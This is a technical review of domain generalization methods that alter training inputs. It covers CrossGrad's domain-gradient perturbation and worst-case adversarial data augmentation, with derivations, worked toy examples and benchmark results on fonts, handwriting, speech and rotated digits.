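# Domain Generalization by Altering Training Inputs: Adversarial Gradient Perturbation and Fourier Amplitude Mixing

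## The problem of unseen domains and the argument for altering training inputs

Domain generalization is the machine learning problem of training a model on data from one or more sources so that it also works on data from a source it has never seen. A source may be a hospital, a speaker, a make of camera or a style of drawing. For example, a classifier may learn to recognize dogs, elephants, giraffes, guitars, horses, houses and people from photographs, paintings and cartoons, after which its users show it pencil sketches. The sketches have no colour, no fur and hardly any background. Neural networks often fail to recognize the objects in such sketches, although people do so easily.

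One family of remedies alters the training images instead of the network. Some of these methods shift the pixels slightly in the direction that most increases a classifier's error. Others change part of the image's Fourier transform, which describes the image as a sum of waves. Researchers hope that after enough such changes, only the stable part of the image, roughly the shape of the dog, still predicts the label.

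Blanchard and colleagues first stated the problem of unseen domains formally in 2011. They wanted software to sort the cells in patients' blood samples, but a classifier trained on past patients did not generalize to new ones. Muandet and colleagues named the problem domain generalization in 2013. *Domain Generalization: A Survey* (Zhou, Liu et al., 2021) recounts this history and adds an example from computer vision, in which Torralba and Efros tested object recognizers across six datasets. One classifier for people was 99.6% accurate on Caltech101, the dataset it was trained on, but 11.8% accurate on LabelMe.

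### Domains, shift and ordinary training

Formally, a domain is a joint distribution $P(x,y)$ over inputs $x$ and labels $y$. It fixes what the images look like and which labels come with them. The sketch example has four domains, one per medium. Photographs, paintings and cartoons are the source domains, sketches are the target domain, and the difference between the source and target distributions is the domain shift. Wang, Lan and colleagues (2021), in *Generalizing to Unseen Domains*, write the goal as finding the function $h$ with the smallest expected loss on the target:

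$$\min_h \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P_{\text{target}}}\big[\ell(h(x),y)\big]$$

Here $\ell$ measures how wrong a prediction is. Training includes no target data, so a method cannot compute the loss on the target domain during training. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (*In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, 2020) point out that every method must therefore assume that something stays the same from source to target. Methods differ in what they assume.

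The usual assumption is that, in $P(x,y)=P(y\mid x)\,P(x)$, the distribution of images, $P(x)$, may change between domains while the probability of each label given an image, $P(y\mid x)$, stays roughly the same. This seems safe for sketches, since a drawing of a giraffe is a giraffe whoever draws it. It does not hold for Colored MNIST, a set of tinted digits that Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz include in their test suite, because there the domain influences the mapping from image to label.

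Ordinary training takes no account of domains. Empirical risk minimization (ERM) pools the $n$ images of all source domains and minimizes the average loss over them:

$$\min_h \; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ell\big(h(x_i),y_i\big)$$

Papers on domain generalization use ERM as their baseline, sometimes under the name DeepAll or Vanilla. Its weakness is that it trains the model to use any cue that predicts the label in the pooled source data. If most of the horses in the photographs stand on grass, green in the lower half of the picture helps predict "horse", but it is useless on a sketch. Researchers use "content" for what determines the label and should stay the same across domains, and "style" for what differs between domains and should not matter. ERM does not favor content over style when both predict well on the source data.

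### One source or several, and no view of the target

Most work assumes several source domains (the multi-source setting) because, as the survey by Zhou and colleagues explains, a model can then discover which patterns are stable across them. For example, grass may go with horses in photographs but not in cartoons. In the single-source setting, the model has only one domain and cannot make this comparison. If it sees only photographs, nothing in the data indicates that fur texture is optional. That knowledge has to come from outside the data, which is one reason altered images matter so much in this setting. *Adversarial Domain Prompt Tuning and Generation for Single Domain Generalization* (2026) even includes image generation in its definition of the task, which is to build a model that performs well on all unseen targets "through generating images in diverse domain styles". Single-source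 methods need no domain labels, so they also run on several sources at once, but methods that have to know which domain each image came from do not work with a single source.

Domain adaptation is the closest relative of domain generalization, and it differs in one respect that changes everything else. In adaptation, the people training the model have data from the target, usually without labels. They would have a folder of unlabelled sketches, and could measure how sketches differ from photographs and correct for it. In generalization they may not look at a single sketch before the test. (Test-time training, which adjusts a finished model on one or a few test images, blurs the line.)

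Researchers take on this harder problem because target data can be scarce, or because the target can be unknown until deployment. Li, Yang and colleagues (2017), in *Deeper, Broader and Artier Domain Generalization*, argue that photographs are so plentiful that one could in principle collect enough from any target, but that there may not be enough examples of a particular style of art, such as sketches. Volpi, Namkoong and colleagues (2018), in *Generalizing to Unseen Domains via Adversarial Data Augmentation*, observe that in robotics every combination of task, robot, environment and camera makes a different target, and that engineers can identify these targets only after deployment.

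### Altering inputs and aligning features

An image classification network has a featurizer, which turns the image into a list of numbers, and a classifier, which turns those numbers into a label. Much of the early work adds a penalty to the featurizer that pushes the features of photographs, paintings and cartoons towards the same distribution. The reasoning is that features that do not vary among the sources should not vary on the target either. One such method, domain-adversarial training, trains a second classifier to predict the domain from the features, while training the featurizer to make that classifier fail.

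Methods that alter inputs put the change in the data. Each training image $x$ gets an altered version $x'$ (an augmented input), which keeps the label of the original, and the network trains on both. Wang and colleagues give the general objective:

$$\min_h \; \mathbb{E}\big[\ell(h(x),y)\big] + \mathbb{E}\big[\ell(h(x'),y)\big]$$

This objective does not require the features of different domains to match. *Generalizing Across Domains via Cross-Gradient Training* (Shankar, Piratla and colleagues, 2018) counts that as an advantage, because knowing the domain can help predict the label. For example, a reader who notices that a writer slants every letter will read the rest of the page better. The paper also describes how alignment can fail. A featurizer can overfit the source domains so thoroughly that its features are just the scores for each label. A domain classifier can learn nothing about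 the domain from those scores beyond what the label already reveals, so both the alignment penalty and the classification loss on the sources are small. The network may still fail on a new domain, because the overfitting happened in the featurizer, before the point where the penalty applies.

That objection to alignment is fair, but it does not show that altering inputs is better. The more serious problem with alignment is that features which are invariant across the sources may not be invariant on the target. Altering inputs has a similar problem, because the altered inputs also come from source data and may not resemble the shift in the target domain.

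Many methods add a further term, the consistency loss. Training on $x$ and $x'$ with the same label asks the network to name the right class both times, but it does not directly ask for the same opinion about the other classes. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *A Fourier-based Framework for Domain Generalization*, give the example of a model that learns from the original images that horses are more like giraffes than like houses, and learns something different from the altered ones. A consistency loss penalizes the disagreement. In its simplest form the full objective for one image is

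$$\ell(h(x),y)+\ell(h(x'),y)+\beta\, D\big(h(x),h(x')\big)$$

where $h(x)$ now stands for the predicted probabilities of all classes, $D$ measures how far apart two sets of probabilities are, and $\beta$ sets the weight of the term. For $D$, Xu and colleagues use the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the two sets agree. They also compare the network with a teacher, a copy whose weights are a slowly moving average of the network's own, and they compare in both directions: the network's output on the altered image with the teacher's on the original, and the other way round.

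The consistency loss does not measure whether predictions are correct. A network that gives every class the same probability on every image is perfectly consistent, and only the two classification losses rule it out. If an alteration has erased the horse from an image, the consistency loss will still push the network to predict "horse".

### Benchmarks and the test protocol

Four benchmarks come up again and again.

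| Benchmark | Domains | Classes | Images |
|---|---|---|---|
| PACS | photo (1,670), art painting (2,048), cartoon (2,344), sketch (3,929) | 7 | 9,991 |
| Office-Home | art, clipart, product, real-world | 65 | about 15,500 |
| Digits-DG | MNIST, MNIST-M, SVHN, SYN | 10 | 24,000 |
| Single-source digits | MNIST for training; SVHN, MNIST-M, SYN and USPS for testing | 10 | 10,000 for training |

The sketch example comes from PACS. Earlier benchmarks contained only photographs, with domains that differed in camera or composition. Li and colleagues thought these were too easy, so they built PACS. Office-Home contains images of everyday objects. Venkateswara and colleagues released it for domain adaptation in *Deep Hashing Network for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2017), and domain generalization researchers later adopted it. Its "product" images, collected from Amazon, show objects without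 a background, and its "real-world" images come from ordinary cameras. Xu and colleagues consider its domain shift, which is mainly in style and viewpoint, much smaller than that of PACS.

The two digit benchmarks use mostly the same datasets. MNIST contains handwritten digits, MNIST-M blends those digits with random colour patches, SVHN has house numbers from street photographs, and SYN has computer-made digits with varying fonts, backgrounds and stroke colours. Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2020) built Digits-DG in *Deep Domain-Adversarial Image Generation for Domain Generalisation* by taking 600 images per class from each of these four datasets and setting aside a fifth for validation. The single-source test, which Volpi and colleagues used, allows only 10,000 MNIST images for training. It also includes USPS, a set of handwritten zip-code digits that looks very much like MNIST. Scores on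 the two benchmarks are not comparable, even on a shared target such as SVHN, because models learn from three domains in Digits-DG and from only one in the single-source test.

Leave-one-domain-out testing is the standard procedure for PACS, Office-Home and Digits-DG. The model trains on three domains and is tested on the fourth, and this is repeated with each domain as the target. PACS therefore yields four accuracies, and papers usually report their average as well. Some work instead reports accuracy on the worst domain, which is more relevant for anyone who cannot choose where the model is deployed.

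The procedure does not specify how to choose a method's settings, such as its learning rate or the strength of its alterations. Xu and colleagues pick the model that does best on held-back images from the source domains. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz describe two other options. One holds out each source domain in turn and averages the accuracies, and has the confusingly similar name leave-one-domain-out cross-validation. The other chooses settings by accuracy on images from the target domain. They call this an oracle and do not accept it as a valid benchmark method, because target images should be unavailable in domain generalization.

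Pretraining may also mean that a target domain is not strictly unseen. Experiments on PACS and Office-Home commonly start from a network pretrained on ImageNet, a very large set of labelled photographs. When photographs are the held-out domain, the network has already been trained on many photographs.

### The argument in four premises

The argument that altering training inputs helps on an unseen domain rests on four premises, though papers rarely lay it out in full. The two techniques are meant to satisfy each premise in different ways.

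1. A method can tell content and style apart in the input. Shankar and colleagues assume that label and domain are at most weakly correlated, so that one can change while the other stays fixed, like the letter A in a new font. Their method, CrossGrad, finds style with a domain gradient, the direction in input space that most increases a domain classifier's loss. Amplitude mix, the method of Xu and colleagues, relies on the Fourier transform instead: for each wave in the image, amplitude gives its strength and phase gives the position of its peaks, and the method treats phase as content and amplitude as style.

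2. The alteration changes style and leaves the label true. Gradient methods try to ensure this by limiting the move. CrossGrad takes small steps, while the worst-case augmentation of Volpi and colleagues, which follows the label classifier's own loss, penalizes distance in feature space (the space of the network's last hidden layer). Amplitude mix keeps the image's own phase and replaces its amplitude with a weighted average of its own and another training image's.

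3. The augmented inputs cover the shifts that the model will meet. CrossGrad relies on domains varying along continuous features, such as the slant of a font or the pitch of a voice, and on the training domains spanning them; worst-case augmentation aims at the hardest distributions within some distance of the source. Amplitude mix draws its partner images from any source domain and its mixing weights at random, to spread the amplitudes widely.

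4. Training on the augmented inputs makes the model rely on content. Gradient methods add the perturbed images to the training loss under their old labels, so that a cue which the perturbation disturbs becomes a poor guide. Amplitude mix does the same with its mixed images, and Xu and colleagues add the consistency loss to press the network further towards phase.

Premises 2 and 3 are in tension. A small alteration almost certainly keeps the label true, but it almost certainly does not turn a photograph into anything like a sketch. A large alteration covers more possible domains but is more likely to damage the features that identify a horse. Shankar and colleagues kept their alterations small because their estimate of the domain features may contain information about the label, in which case a large change could alter the label too. How large an alteration can be depends on premise 1, on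 how cleanly the method separates style from content, and that depends partly on the task. If zebras were added to the seven classes of PACS, surface pattern would change from style to content, because it would help distinguish zebras from horses.

Premise 4 is a claim about what networks learn, and it does not follow from the other three. A large network could use grass to recognize the original photographs and outlines to recognize the altered ones. It would classify both correctly and its predictions would agree, so the classification losses and the consistency loss would all be low. Shankar and colleagues worry about a similar problem, in which a network learns a separate classifier for each training domain. Their perturbations are meant to make that solution harder to learn, but experiments are needed to show whether they do.

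## Perturbing inputs along a domain classifier's gradient

CrossGrad trains two networks side by side, one to predict the label and the other to predict which domain the input came from. The domain network is there mainly to supply a gradient. CrossGrad moves each training input a small step along this gradient, which makes the domain harder to recognize, and trains the label network on the changed input with its original label.

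### A model of what a domain does to an input

Shankar and colleagues assume that a domain $d$, such as a font, produces a vector of continuous features $g$, such as letter slant and ligature size. The label $y$ and $g$ then combine in some complicated way to produce the input $x$. The training data contain $x$, $y$ and $d$, but not $g$. At test time the network receives only $x$.

The model needs $g$ because domains are discrete. If a font is only a name, then nothing about a new font follows from the old ones. If it is a point in a space of slants and widths, the new font may lie among the old ones. Shankar and colleagues assume that it does. Write $\mathcal{D}$ for the set of all domains and $S$ for the training domains. The assumption is

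$$P(g)=\sum_{d\in\mathcal{D}}P(g\mid d)\,P(d)\;\approx\;\sum_{d\in S}P(g\mid d)\,\frac{P(d)}{P(S)}$$

The right-hand side is the distribution of $g$ over the training domains alone. Together, the training fonts must cover the range of slants and widths of the test fonts, though no single training font has to resemble a test font.

If this holds, a network can first estimate the domain features of an input, $\hat g$, and then predict the label from $x$ and $\hat g$ together. CrossGrad does this literally, by feeding $\hat g$ into one of the label network's later layers. The ideal augmentation would then replace an input's $g$ with a random draw from $P(g)$, keep $y$, and rebuild $x$. Nobody can do that, since $g$ is hidden, the mixing is unknown, and the estimate $\hat g$ may contain label information. So Shankar and colleagues settle for a small step in the input itself:

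$$x'=x+\epsilon\,\nabla_x J_d(x,d)$$

Here $J_d$ is the cross-entropy loss of the domain network, which computes $\hat g$ from $x$ and then uses $\hat g$ to compute a probability for each training domain.

The argument was about changing $g$, but the step changes pixels. An appendix to the paper connects the two. Suppose we want to move $\hat g$ along its own gradient, $\nabla_{\hat g}J_d$, and we search for an input with the new features by gradient descent on the squared distance between the current and desired features. If $M$ is the matrix of partial derivatives of $\hat g$ with respect to $x$, the first step of the search changes $x$ in the direction $M^\top\nabla_{\hat g}J_d$, which by the chain rule is exactly $\nabla_x J_d$. This is only the first step, though, and it changes $\hat g$ by roughly $\epsilon MM^\top\nabla_{\hat g}J_d$. The factor $MM^\top$ can change the size or direction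 of the intended move.

### The algorithm

Let $J_l$ be the loss of the label network. Each round of training has five steps.

1. Draw a batch of inputs $X$ with their labels $Y$ and domains $D$.
2. Perturb the inputs along the domain gradient: $X_d=X+\epsilon_l\nabla_X J_d(X,D)$.
3. Perturb the same inputs along the label gradient: $X_l=X+\epsilon_d\nabla_X J_l(X,Y)$.
4. Update the label network to reduce $(1-\alpha_l)\,J_l(X,Y)+\alpha_l\,J_l(X_d,Y)$.
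5. Update the domain network to reduce $(1-\alpha_d)\,J_d(X,D)+\alpha_d\,J_d(X_l,D)$.

The subscript of each step size $\epsilon$ indicates which network will train on the perturbed inputs, and the weights $\alpha$ set how much those inputs count. The "cross" in the name refers to steps 4 and 5, where each network trains on inputs perturbed along the other network's gradient.

Step 4 is the augmentation. Step 5 is needed because step 2 is safe only if the domain gradient contains little label information. Suppose one writer in the training set wrote mostly A's. The domain network can then use the shape of an A as evidence for that writer, so making the writer harder to recognize will also make the A look less like an A. Step 5 trains the domain network on inputs whose label evidence has been weakened but whose domain is unchanged, which makes the shape of the letter a less reliable cue for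 the writer.

How much this matters depends on how strongly labels and domains are correlated. Shankar and colleagues note that CrossGrad would reduce to ordinary adversarial training if the correlation were perfect, and that removing the domain signal should work well if there were no correlation. They designed CrossGrad for the cases in between.

They also report that training the two networks together worked better than training them independently, but they give no numbers. Their other evidence is a plot of $\hat g$ for digits rotated by 30 and 45 degrees, in which the points do not cluster by digit, so the domain features seem to contain little label information. This is weak support for step 5, because every angle in that dataset has the same digits in the same proportions. Knowing the digit didn't help predict the angle, so a domain network trained without step 5 might have ignored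 it too.

### A worked example in two dimensions

Take inputs with two coordinates. The first is evidence for the label, which is $+1$ when the coordinate is positive and $-1$ when it is negative. The second is evidence for the domain, also $+1$ or $-1$. A logistic domain classifier with weights $v$ has the loss and gradient

$$J_d=\log\!\big(1+e^{-d\,v\cdot x}\big),\qquad \nabla_xJ_d=-d\,\sigma(-d\,v\cdot x)\,v$$

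where $\sigma(t)=1/(1+e^{-t})$.

Let $x=(1,1)$, with true domain $+1$, and let the weights be $v=(0,1)$, so that the classifier depends only on the second coordinate. Then $v\cdot x=1$ and $\sigma(-1)\approx0.27$, so the gradient is $(0,-0.27)$. With a step size of 2, the new input is $x'\approx(1,\,0.46)$. The classifier's probability for the true domain falls from 0.73 to 0.61, while the label evidence stays at 1.

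If the weights are tilted towards the label direction, to $v=(1,1)$, then $v\cdot x=2$ and $\sigma(-2)\approx0.12$, and the same step size gives $x'\approx(0.76,\,0.76)$. This step removes about a quarter of the label evidence but leaves the label correct. A step size of 10 would move the input to about $(-0.19,-0.19)$, on the wrong side of zero, and the label network would still train on it as a $+1$. With the untilted weights, a step size of 10 gives $(1,-1.69)$, and the label stays correct. The largest safe step therefore depends on the domain classifier's tilt.

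The example also shows how step 5 counteracts the tilt. With a label classifier whose weights are $(1,0)$, the perturbation turns $x$ into $x_l\approx(0.46,\,1)$. When a logistic domain classifier trains on an input from domain $+1$, the update adds a positive multiple of that input to its weights. Training on $(1,1)$ therefore raises both weights equally, while training on $(0.46,1)$ raises the label weight less than half as much as the domain weight. At a perturbation step size of 4, the first coordinate of $x_l$ falls just below zero, so the update lowers the label weight. Smaller steps make the correction weaker.

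Piratla, Netrapalli and Sarawagi (2020), two of whom had worked on CrossGrad, argue in *Efficient Domain Generalization via Common-Specific Low-Rank Decomposition* that some tilt may be unavoidable. In their toy model, each input is the sum of noise, a common feature whose relation to the label is the same in every domain, and a domain-specific feature whose relation to the label varies. The spread of the noise also differs between domains, so the common feature contains some information about the domain. The domain gradient will then have a component along the common feature, the perturbed inputs will vary in it, and the label classifier will learn to put less weight on the feature it should rely on.

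This objection is right in principle, but it doesn't establish how large the effect is. Piratla's doctoral thesis, *Robustness, Evaluation and Adaptation of Machine Learning Models in the Wild* (2022), shows CrossGrad working on nearly the same toy model, again with noise that differs between domains. The perturbed points spread out along the domain-specific coordinate, and the fitted boundary is closer to the ideal one than ERM's is. Neither work measures the leak in a network trained on real images.

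### Fonts, handwriting and speech

Shankar and colleagues tested CrossGrad on three recognition tasks with many natural domains: 36 letters and digits in 109 fonts, 111 Devanagari characters written by 74 people, and spoken commands from a Google dataset with 1,888 speakers, 100 of whom they used for training. In each task, they tested on fonts, writers or speakers that did not appear in training, and they chose the settings using a third, separate group.

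The most informative comparison is with label-gradient perturbation (LabelGrad). This is standard adversarial training, in which the label network trains on $X_l$ instead of $X_d$ and there is no domain network. (Worst-case augmentation follows the same gradient.) Shankar and colleagues chose step sizes that made the largest change to any pixel similar in both methods, so any difference in their results should come from the direction of the step.

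| Method | Fonts | Handwriting | Speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 68.5 | 82.5 | 72.6 |
| Domain-adversarial training | 68.9 | 83.8 | 70.4 |
| Label-gradient perturbation | 71.4 | 86.3 | 72.7 |
| CrossGrad | 72.6 | 88.6 | 73.5 |

CrossGrad has the highest accuracy in every column. But label-gradient perturbation, which requires no domain labels, gives more than half of CrossGrad's gain over ERM on two tasks: 2.9 of 4.1 points on fonts and 3.8 of 6.1 on handwriting. Speech is the only task where nearly the whole gain depends on the domain gradient, and that gain is less than one point.

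Perturbing inputs along the label gradient can help with new domains because it changes style to the extent that the label classifier currently relies on it. In the two-dimensional example, the label gradient erodes the label evidence and leaves the domain coordinate alone, but that example assumed a perfect label classifier. If the classifier has also picked up some style, with weights $(1,0.5)$, its gradient moves both coordinates, and a step size of 2 takes $(1,1)$ to about $(0.64,\,0.82)$. Two thirds of that movement is in content, whereas a clean domain gradient changes only style.

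These experiments used small convolutional networks. With a larger ResNet, CrossGrad raised accuracy from 80.2 to 82.4 on fonts and from 91.5 to 92.1 on handwriting, where it had added 6.1 points with the small network. Switching to the ResNet raised accuracy by 11.7 points on fonts and 9.0 on handwriting, more than CrossGrad added to either network.

The speech dataset has enough speakers to vary the number of training domains while keeping the test speakers fixed. The table gives ERM's accuracy and how many points each method raised or lowered it.

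| Training speakers | ERM | Label-gradient perturbation | CrossGrad |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 62.2 | +1.4 | +2.3 |
| 100 | 72.6 | +0.1 | +0.9 |
| 200 | 79.1 | −0.1 | +0.7 |
| 1,000 | 88.3 | −0.7 | −0.4 |

The drop in accuracy at 1,000 speakers is not statistically significant and is best read as no effect. The trend fits the model, because perturbed inputs can fill some of the gaps between 40 speakers' voices, but few gaps remain with 1,000. Going from 40 speakers to 100 raised the accuracy of ERM by 10.4 points, more than four times what CrossGrad added at 40, so recording more speakers is probably the better first step where possible.

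Some of the same researchers later measured smaller gains. Piratla and colleagues repeated the handwriting experiment with a larger set of 106 writers and three runs per setting. CrossGrad raised accuracy from ERM's 74.5 to 75.3 with 25 training writers and from 83.2 to 83.8 with 50, but both methods scored 85.5 with 76. The standard deviations were between 0.3 and 0.8, so the gains are not much larger than the noise. On a second handwriting set, of Nepali consonants by 41 writers, CrossGrad scored 82.6 and ERM 83.4. On speech, the gains were 0.7 points with 50 speakers, 0.4 with 100, 0.1 with 200 and 0.4 with 1,000.

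The handwriting result is the most worrying. The original experiment trained on 60% of 74 writers, or about 44, and found a gain of 6.1 points over a baseline of 82.5. The rerun trained on 50 writers and had almost the same baseline, but found a gain of only 0.6. Piratla attributes the discrepancy to implementation differences, one of which may be an extra normalization layer that the rerun gave to every method. Whatever the cause, a gain that shrinks tenfold between two implementations by overlapping teams is unreliable. The reruns also omit label-gradient perturbation, so the only evidence comparing the two gradients is in the original tables, which give single figures without standard deviations.

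CrossGrad is also slow because it trains a second network and computes two extra gradients with respect to the input for every batch. Piratla and colleagues found that it took three to four times as long as their method, which splits only the last layer into common and domain-specific parts. Their method takes about 1.1 times as long as ERM and scored 87.3 with 76 writers, 1.8 points above CrossGrad.

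### Rotated digits, and why the method interpolates

Fonts and voices differ in many ways at once, so it is hard to see which new domains CrossGrad can reach. Rotated MNIST is simpler because its six domains contain handwritten digits rotated by 0, 15, 30, 45, 60 and 75 degrees. This makes $g$ effectively one number, although the domain network receives the angles as unordered categories. *Learning Robust Representations by Projecting Superficial Statistics Out* (2019) describes the usual protocol, in which researchers sample 1,000 images, 100 of each digit, and rotate the same 1,000 to every angle. Shankar and colleagues ran leave-one-domain-out tests on the six angles.

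| Held-out angle | 0° | 15° | 30° | 45° | 60° | 75° |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Domain-adversarial training | 86.7 | 98.0 | 97.8 | 97.4 | 96.9 | 89.1 |
| Label-gradient perturbation | 89.7 | 97.8 | 98.0 | 97.1 | 96.6 | 92.1 |
| CrossGrad | 88.3 | 98.6 | 98.0 | 97.7 | 97.7 | 91.4 |

CrossGrad matches or beats label-gradient perturbation at the four middle angles but does worse at the two end angles, the only ones that do not lie between two training angles. Averaged over all six angles, the two methods are nearly equal, at 95.3 and 95.2.

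The formula for the domain gradient explains this. Let $z_k$ be the domain network's score for training domain $k$ and $p_k$ the probability that it derives from the scores. For an input from domain $d$, the gradient of the cross-entropy loss works out to

$$\nabla_xJ_d=\sum_{k\neq d}p_k\,\big(\nabla_xz_k-\nabla_xz_d\big)$$

Each term moves the input towards another training domain $k$ and away from its own, weighted by the probability the network assigns to $k$. Domains outside the training set have no term. If 45 degrees is held out, a digit at 30 degrees is most easily confused with its neighbours at 15 and 60, and a step towards 60 passes through the features that a digit at 45 would have. If 75 degrees is held out instead, a digit at 60 has neighbours only on one side, so the gradient moves it back towards 45, and no training digit moves towards 75.

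To look for this behaviour in the domain features, Shankar and colleagues projected $\hat g$ onto two dimensions. The digits at 45 degrees lay between those at 30 and 60, so the network had recovered the order of the angles from unordered domain labels. After perturbation, the features of digits at 45 degrees scattered into the regions of 30 and 60. This shows that the steps move $\hat g$ as intended, but not that the perturbed images look like rotated digits, since a small change to many pixels can move a network's features a long way without turning the digit. The accuracies at the middle angles are better evidence that the steps help, though the margins there are about one point or less.

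The label gradient is not restricted this way because it does not depend on which other domains are in the training set. That may be why it does better at the ends, but no experiment isolates the reason.

The comparison includes two earlier domain generalization methods but no ERM baseline, so it is hard to say how much either perturbation adds on this dataset. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz later measured 98.0 on average for plain ERM, but they used the full MNIST training data instead of a 1,000-image subset. Piratla and colleagues warn that papers on rotated MNIST use different splits, training sizes and networks, so their scores are not very comparable. Their own version is a harder test of extrapolation, with training angles from 15 to 75 degrees and test angles of 0 and 90. ERM scored 98.3 on the training angles and 93.6 on the new ones, but they did not run CrossGrad on this version.

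Piratla later judged that CrossGrad "cannot generalize far beyond the training domains". He attributes this to the size of the step, because the method searches only a small neighbourhood of each input to avoid changing the label. The rotated digits suggest that the direction of the step is also a problem. A larger step would not fix this, since moving a digit at 60 degrees further towards 45 does not bring it closer to 75.

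Shankar and colleagues leave open whether this picture also holds for domains that differ in many ways at once, or for categorical domains. Piratla doubts that it holds for categorical domains, and he blames the benchmarks. He argues that in PACS and Office-Home, the differences among the training domains are unrelated to the difference between them and the test domain, and that a model trained on rotated images may not work on blurred ones. CrossGrad's assumption leads to the same conclusion for the sketches in PACS, because it gives no reason to expect a gain unless photographs, paintings and cartoons together already span the features in which a sketch differs.

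## Worst-case examples built from a single source

Volpi and colleagues proposed a worst-case augmentation that needs only one training domain, whereas CrossGrad needs at least two. Later papers call it adversarial data augmentation (ADA). ADA uses the label classifier's loss to build harder versions of the training images, then trains the network on them together with the originals. This is meant to prepare the network for the worst domain within some distance of the source, so that it can also handle any milder one.

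### The hardest distribution near the source

Let $P_0$ be the source distribution and $\theta$ the network's weights. ADA starts from the problem

$$\min_\theta\;\sup_{P:\,D_\theta(P,P_0)\le\rho}\;\mathbb{E}_{P}\big[\ell(\theta;(X,Y))\big]$$

The inner maximization finds the distribution within distance $\rho$ of the source that has the largest expected loss, and the outer minimization chooses weights that make this loss small. If the network solved the problem exactly, its expected loss on any target within $\rho$ of the source would be guaranteed not to exceed the worst-case value. The usefulness of this guarantee depends on the distance $D_\theta$, which determines which domains count as near.

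$D_\theta$ is a Wasserstein distance. If each distribution is a pile of sand, the Wasserstein distance is the least total work needed to reshape one pile into the other, given the work of moving a grain between any two points. Volpi and colleagues chose it because it allows $P$ to contain images that never occur in the source. A limit on the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the source would only allow $P$ to change how common each source image is, so $P$ could not contain coloured digits if the source had only grey ones.

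The cost of moving an image $x$ with label $y$ to an image $x'$ with label $y'$ is

$$c_\theta\big((x,y),(x',y')\big)=\tfrac12\|g(x)-g(x')\|_2^2+\infty\cdot\mathbf{1}\{y\neq y'\}$$

where $g(x)$ is the output of the last hidden layer. The infinite cost rules out any change of label, and the rest of the cost is a distance in feature space. Volpi and colleagues call this the semantic space, since earlier work had suggested that distances between the learned features of large networks correspond to differences in meaning. Colouring a grey digit changes most of its pixels, but it costs little if colour hardly affects the features.

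This is the main difference from adversarial training against attacks that change pixels too slightly for a person to notice. Sinha, Namkoong and Duchi had already proposed nearly the same min-max problem as a defence against such attacks. They measured the distance between images in pixels, which keeps each new image close to its original. That suits small changes, but a photographed house number differs from a handwritten digit in almost every pixel.

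### From distributions to single images

Searching over all distributions within a fixed distance is intractable, so ADA replaces the limit $\rho$ with a price $\gamma$ per unit of distance:

$$\min_\theta\;\sup_P\Big\{\mathbb{E}_P\big[\ell(\theta;(X,Y))\big]-\gamma D_\theta(P,P_0)\Big\}$$

A high price corresponds to a small $\rho$. The penalty form also makes the search much easier. Moving one image affects only that image's loss and that image's cost, so the search over distributions splits into a separate search for each training image $x_0$ with label $y_0$:

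$$\phi_\gamma(\theta;(x_0,y_0))=\sup_x\Big\{\ell(\theta;(x,y_0))-\tfrac{\gamma}{2}\|g(x)-g(x_0)\|_2^2\Big\}$$

Training should then minimize the average of $\phi_\gamma$ over the source images. Under suitable conditions, the gradient of $\phi_\gamma$ with respect to the weights equals the gradient of the ordinary loss at the worst-case image, so it is enough to find that image and train on it in the usual way. ADA does this approximately, in $K$ rounds of four steps.

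1. Train the network on the current dataset for a while (100 updates in the digit experiments).
2. Copy a random sample of images from the dataset, as many as the source originally contained.
3. Change each copy by gradient ascent on the loss minus the penalty (15 steps for digits).
4. Add the changed copies to the dataset with their old labels.

After the last round, the network trains on the source images and all the altered copies. With 10,000 source images and four rounds, the final dataset has 50,000 images. From the second round on, some copies start from images that an earlier round has already changed. The penalty measures only the distance from that starting point, so an image can move further over several rounds than $\gamma$ would allow in one.

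The right $\gamma$ depends on how far the target domain is from the source, which nobody knows during training. Volpi and colleagues therefore trained an ensemble of seven networks, with $\gamma$ from 1 down to $10^{-6}$, and used whichever network was most confident about each test image. They report higher accuracy than with a single network, except on USPS. In *Learning to Learn Single Domain Generalization*, Qiao, Zhao and Peng (2020) report an average accuracy on digits of 55.8% for the ensemble and 54.6% for a single ADA network. The ensemble had about seven times as many parameters and took about seven times as long per image as a single network.

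### The regularizer implied by the penalty

For large $\gamma$, training on worst-case images is roughly the same as adding one term to the ordinary loss. To derive it, assume that some image exists for every possible feature vector, so that the search can run over features directly. Let $z=g(x_0)$, and let $\delta$ be the change in features. To first order,

$$\ell(z+\delta)-\tfrac{\gamma}{2}\|\delta\|^2\;\approx\;\ell(z)+\nabla_z\ell\cdot\delta-\tfrac{\gamma}{2}\|\delta\|^2$$

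The right-hand side is largest at $\delta=\nabla_z\ell/\gamma$. Substituting this value gives

$$\phi_\gamma\;\approx\;\ell+\frac{1}{2\gamma}\|\nabla_z\ell\|_2^2$$

The main text of the ADA paper has $1/\gamma$ instead of $1/(2\gamma)$, both in this expansion and in the theorem that makes it precise. The proof in the appendix gives $1/(2\gamma)$.

A one-dimensional example shows that the correct factor is $1/(2\gamma)$ rather than $1/\gamma$. For an image with label $+1$, the logistic loss is $\ell(z)=\log(1+e^{-z})$. At $z=1$ with $\gamma=2$, the gradient is $-0.269$ and its square is 0.0723. Solving the maximization numerically gives a worst-case feature of about 0.85, where the loss minus the penalty is 0.020 higher than the original loss. The formula predicts an increase of 0.018 with $1/(2\gamma)$ and 0.036 with $1/\gamma$. The curvature of the loss accounts for most of the difference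 between 0.018 and 0.020.

The missing factor also affects the theorem, whose printed lower bound on the increase is $\|\nabla_z\ell\|^2/(\gamma+L)$, where $L$ is a constant that depends on the classifier's weights. In this example $L=1$, so the bound is 0.024, but the true increase is only 0.020. Halving the bound, as the proof does, removes the contradiction.

For a softmax classifier with a weight vector $w_j$ for each class $j$ and predicted probabilities $p_j$, the gradient is $\sum_j p_jw_j-w_y$, where $y$ is the true class. The added term is therefore proportional to the squared distance between the true class's weight vector and the average of all the weight vectors, weighted by the predicted probabilities. This term pulls the average towards the true class's weight vector, whereas ridge regression, a standard regularizer, shrinks all weights towards zero. The term is zero for an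 image when the network gives the correct label a probability of 1.

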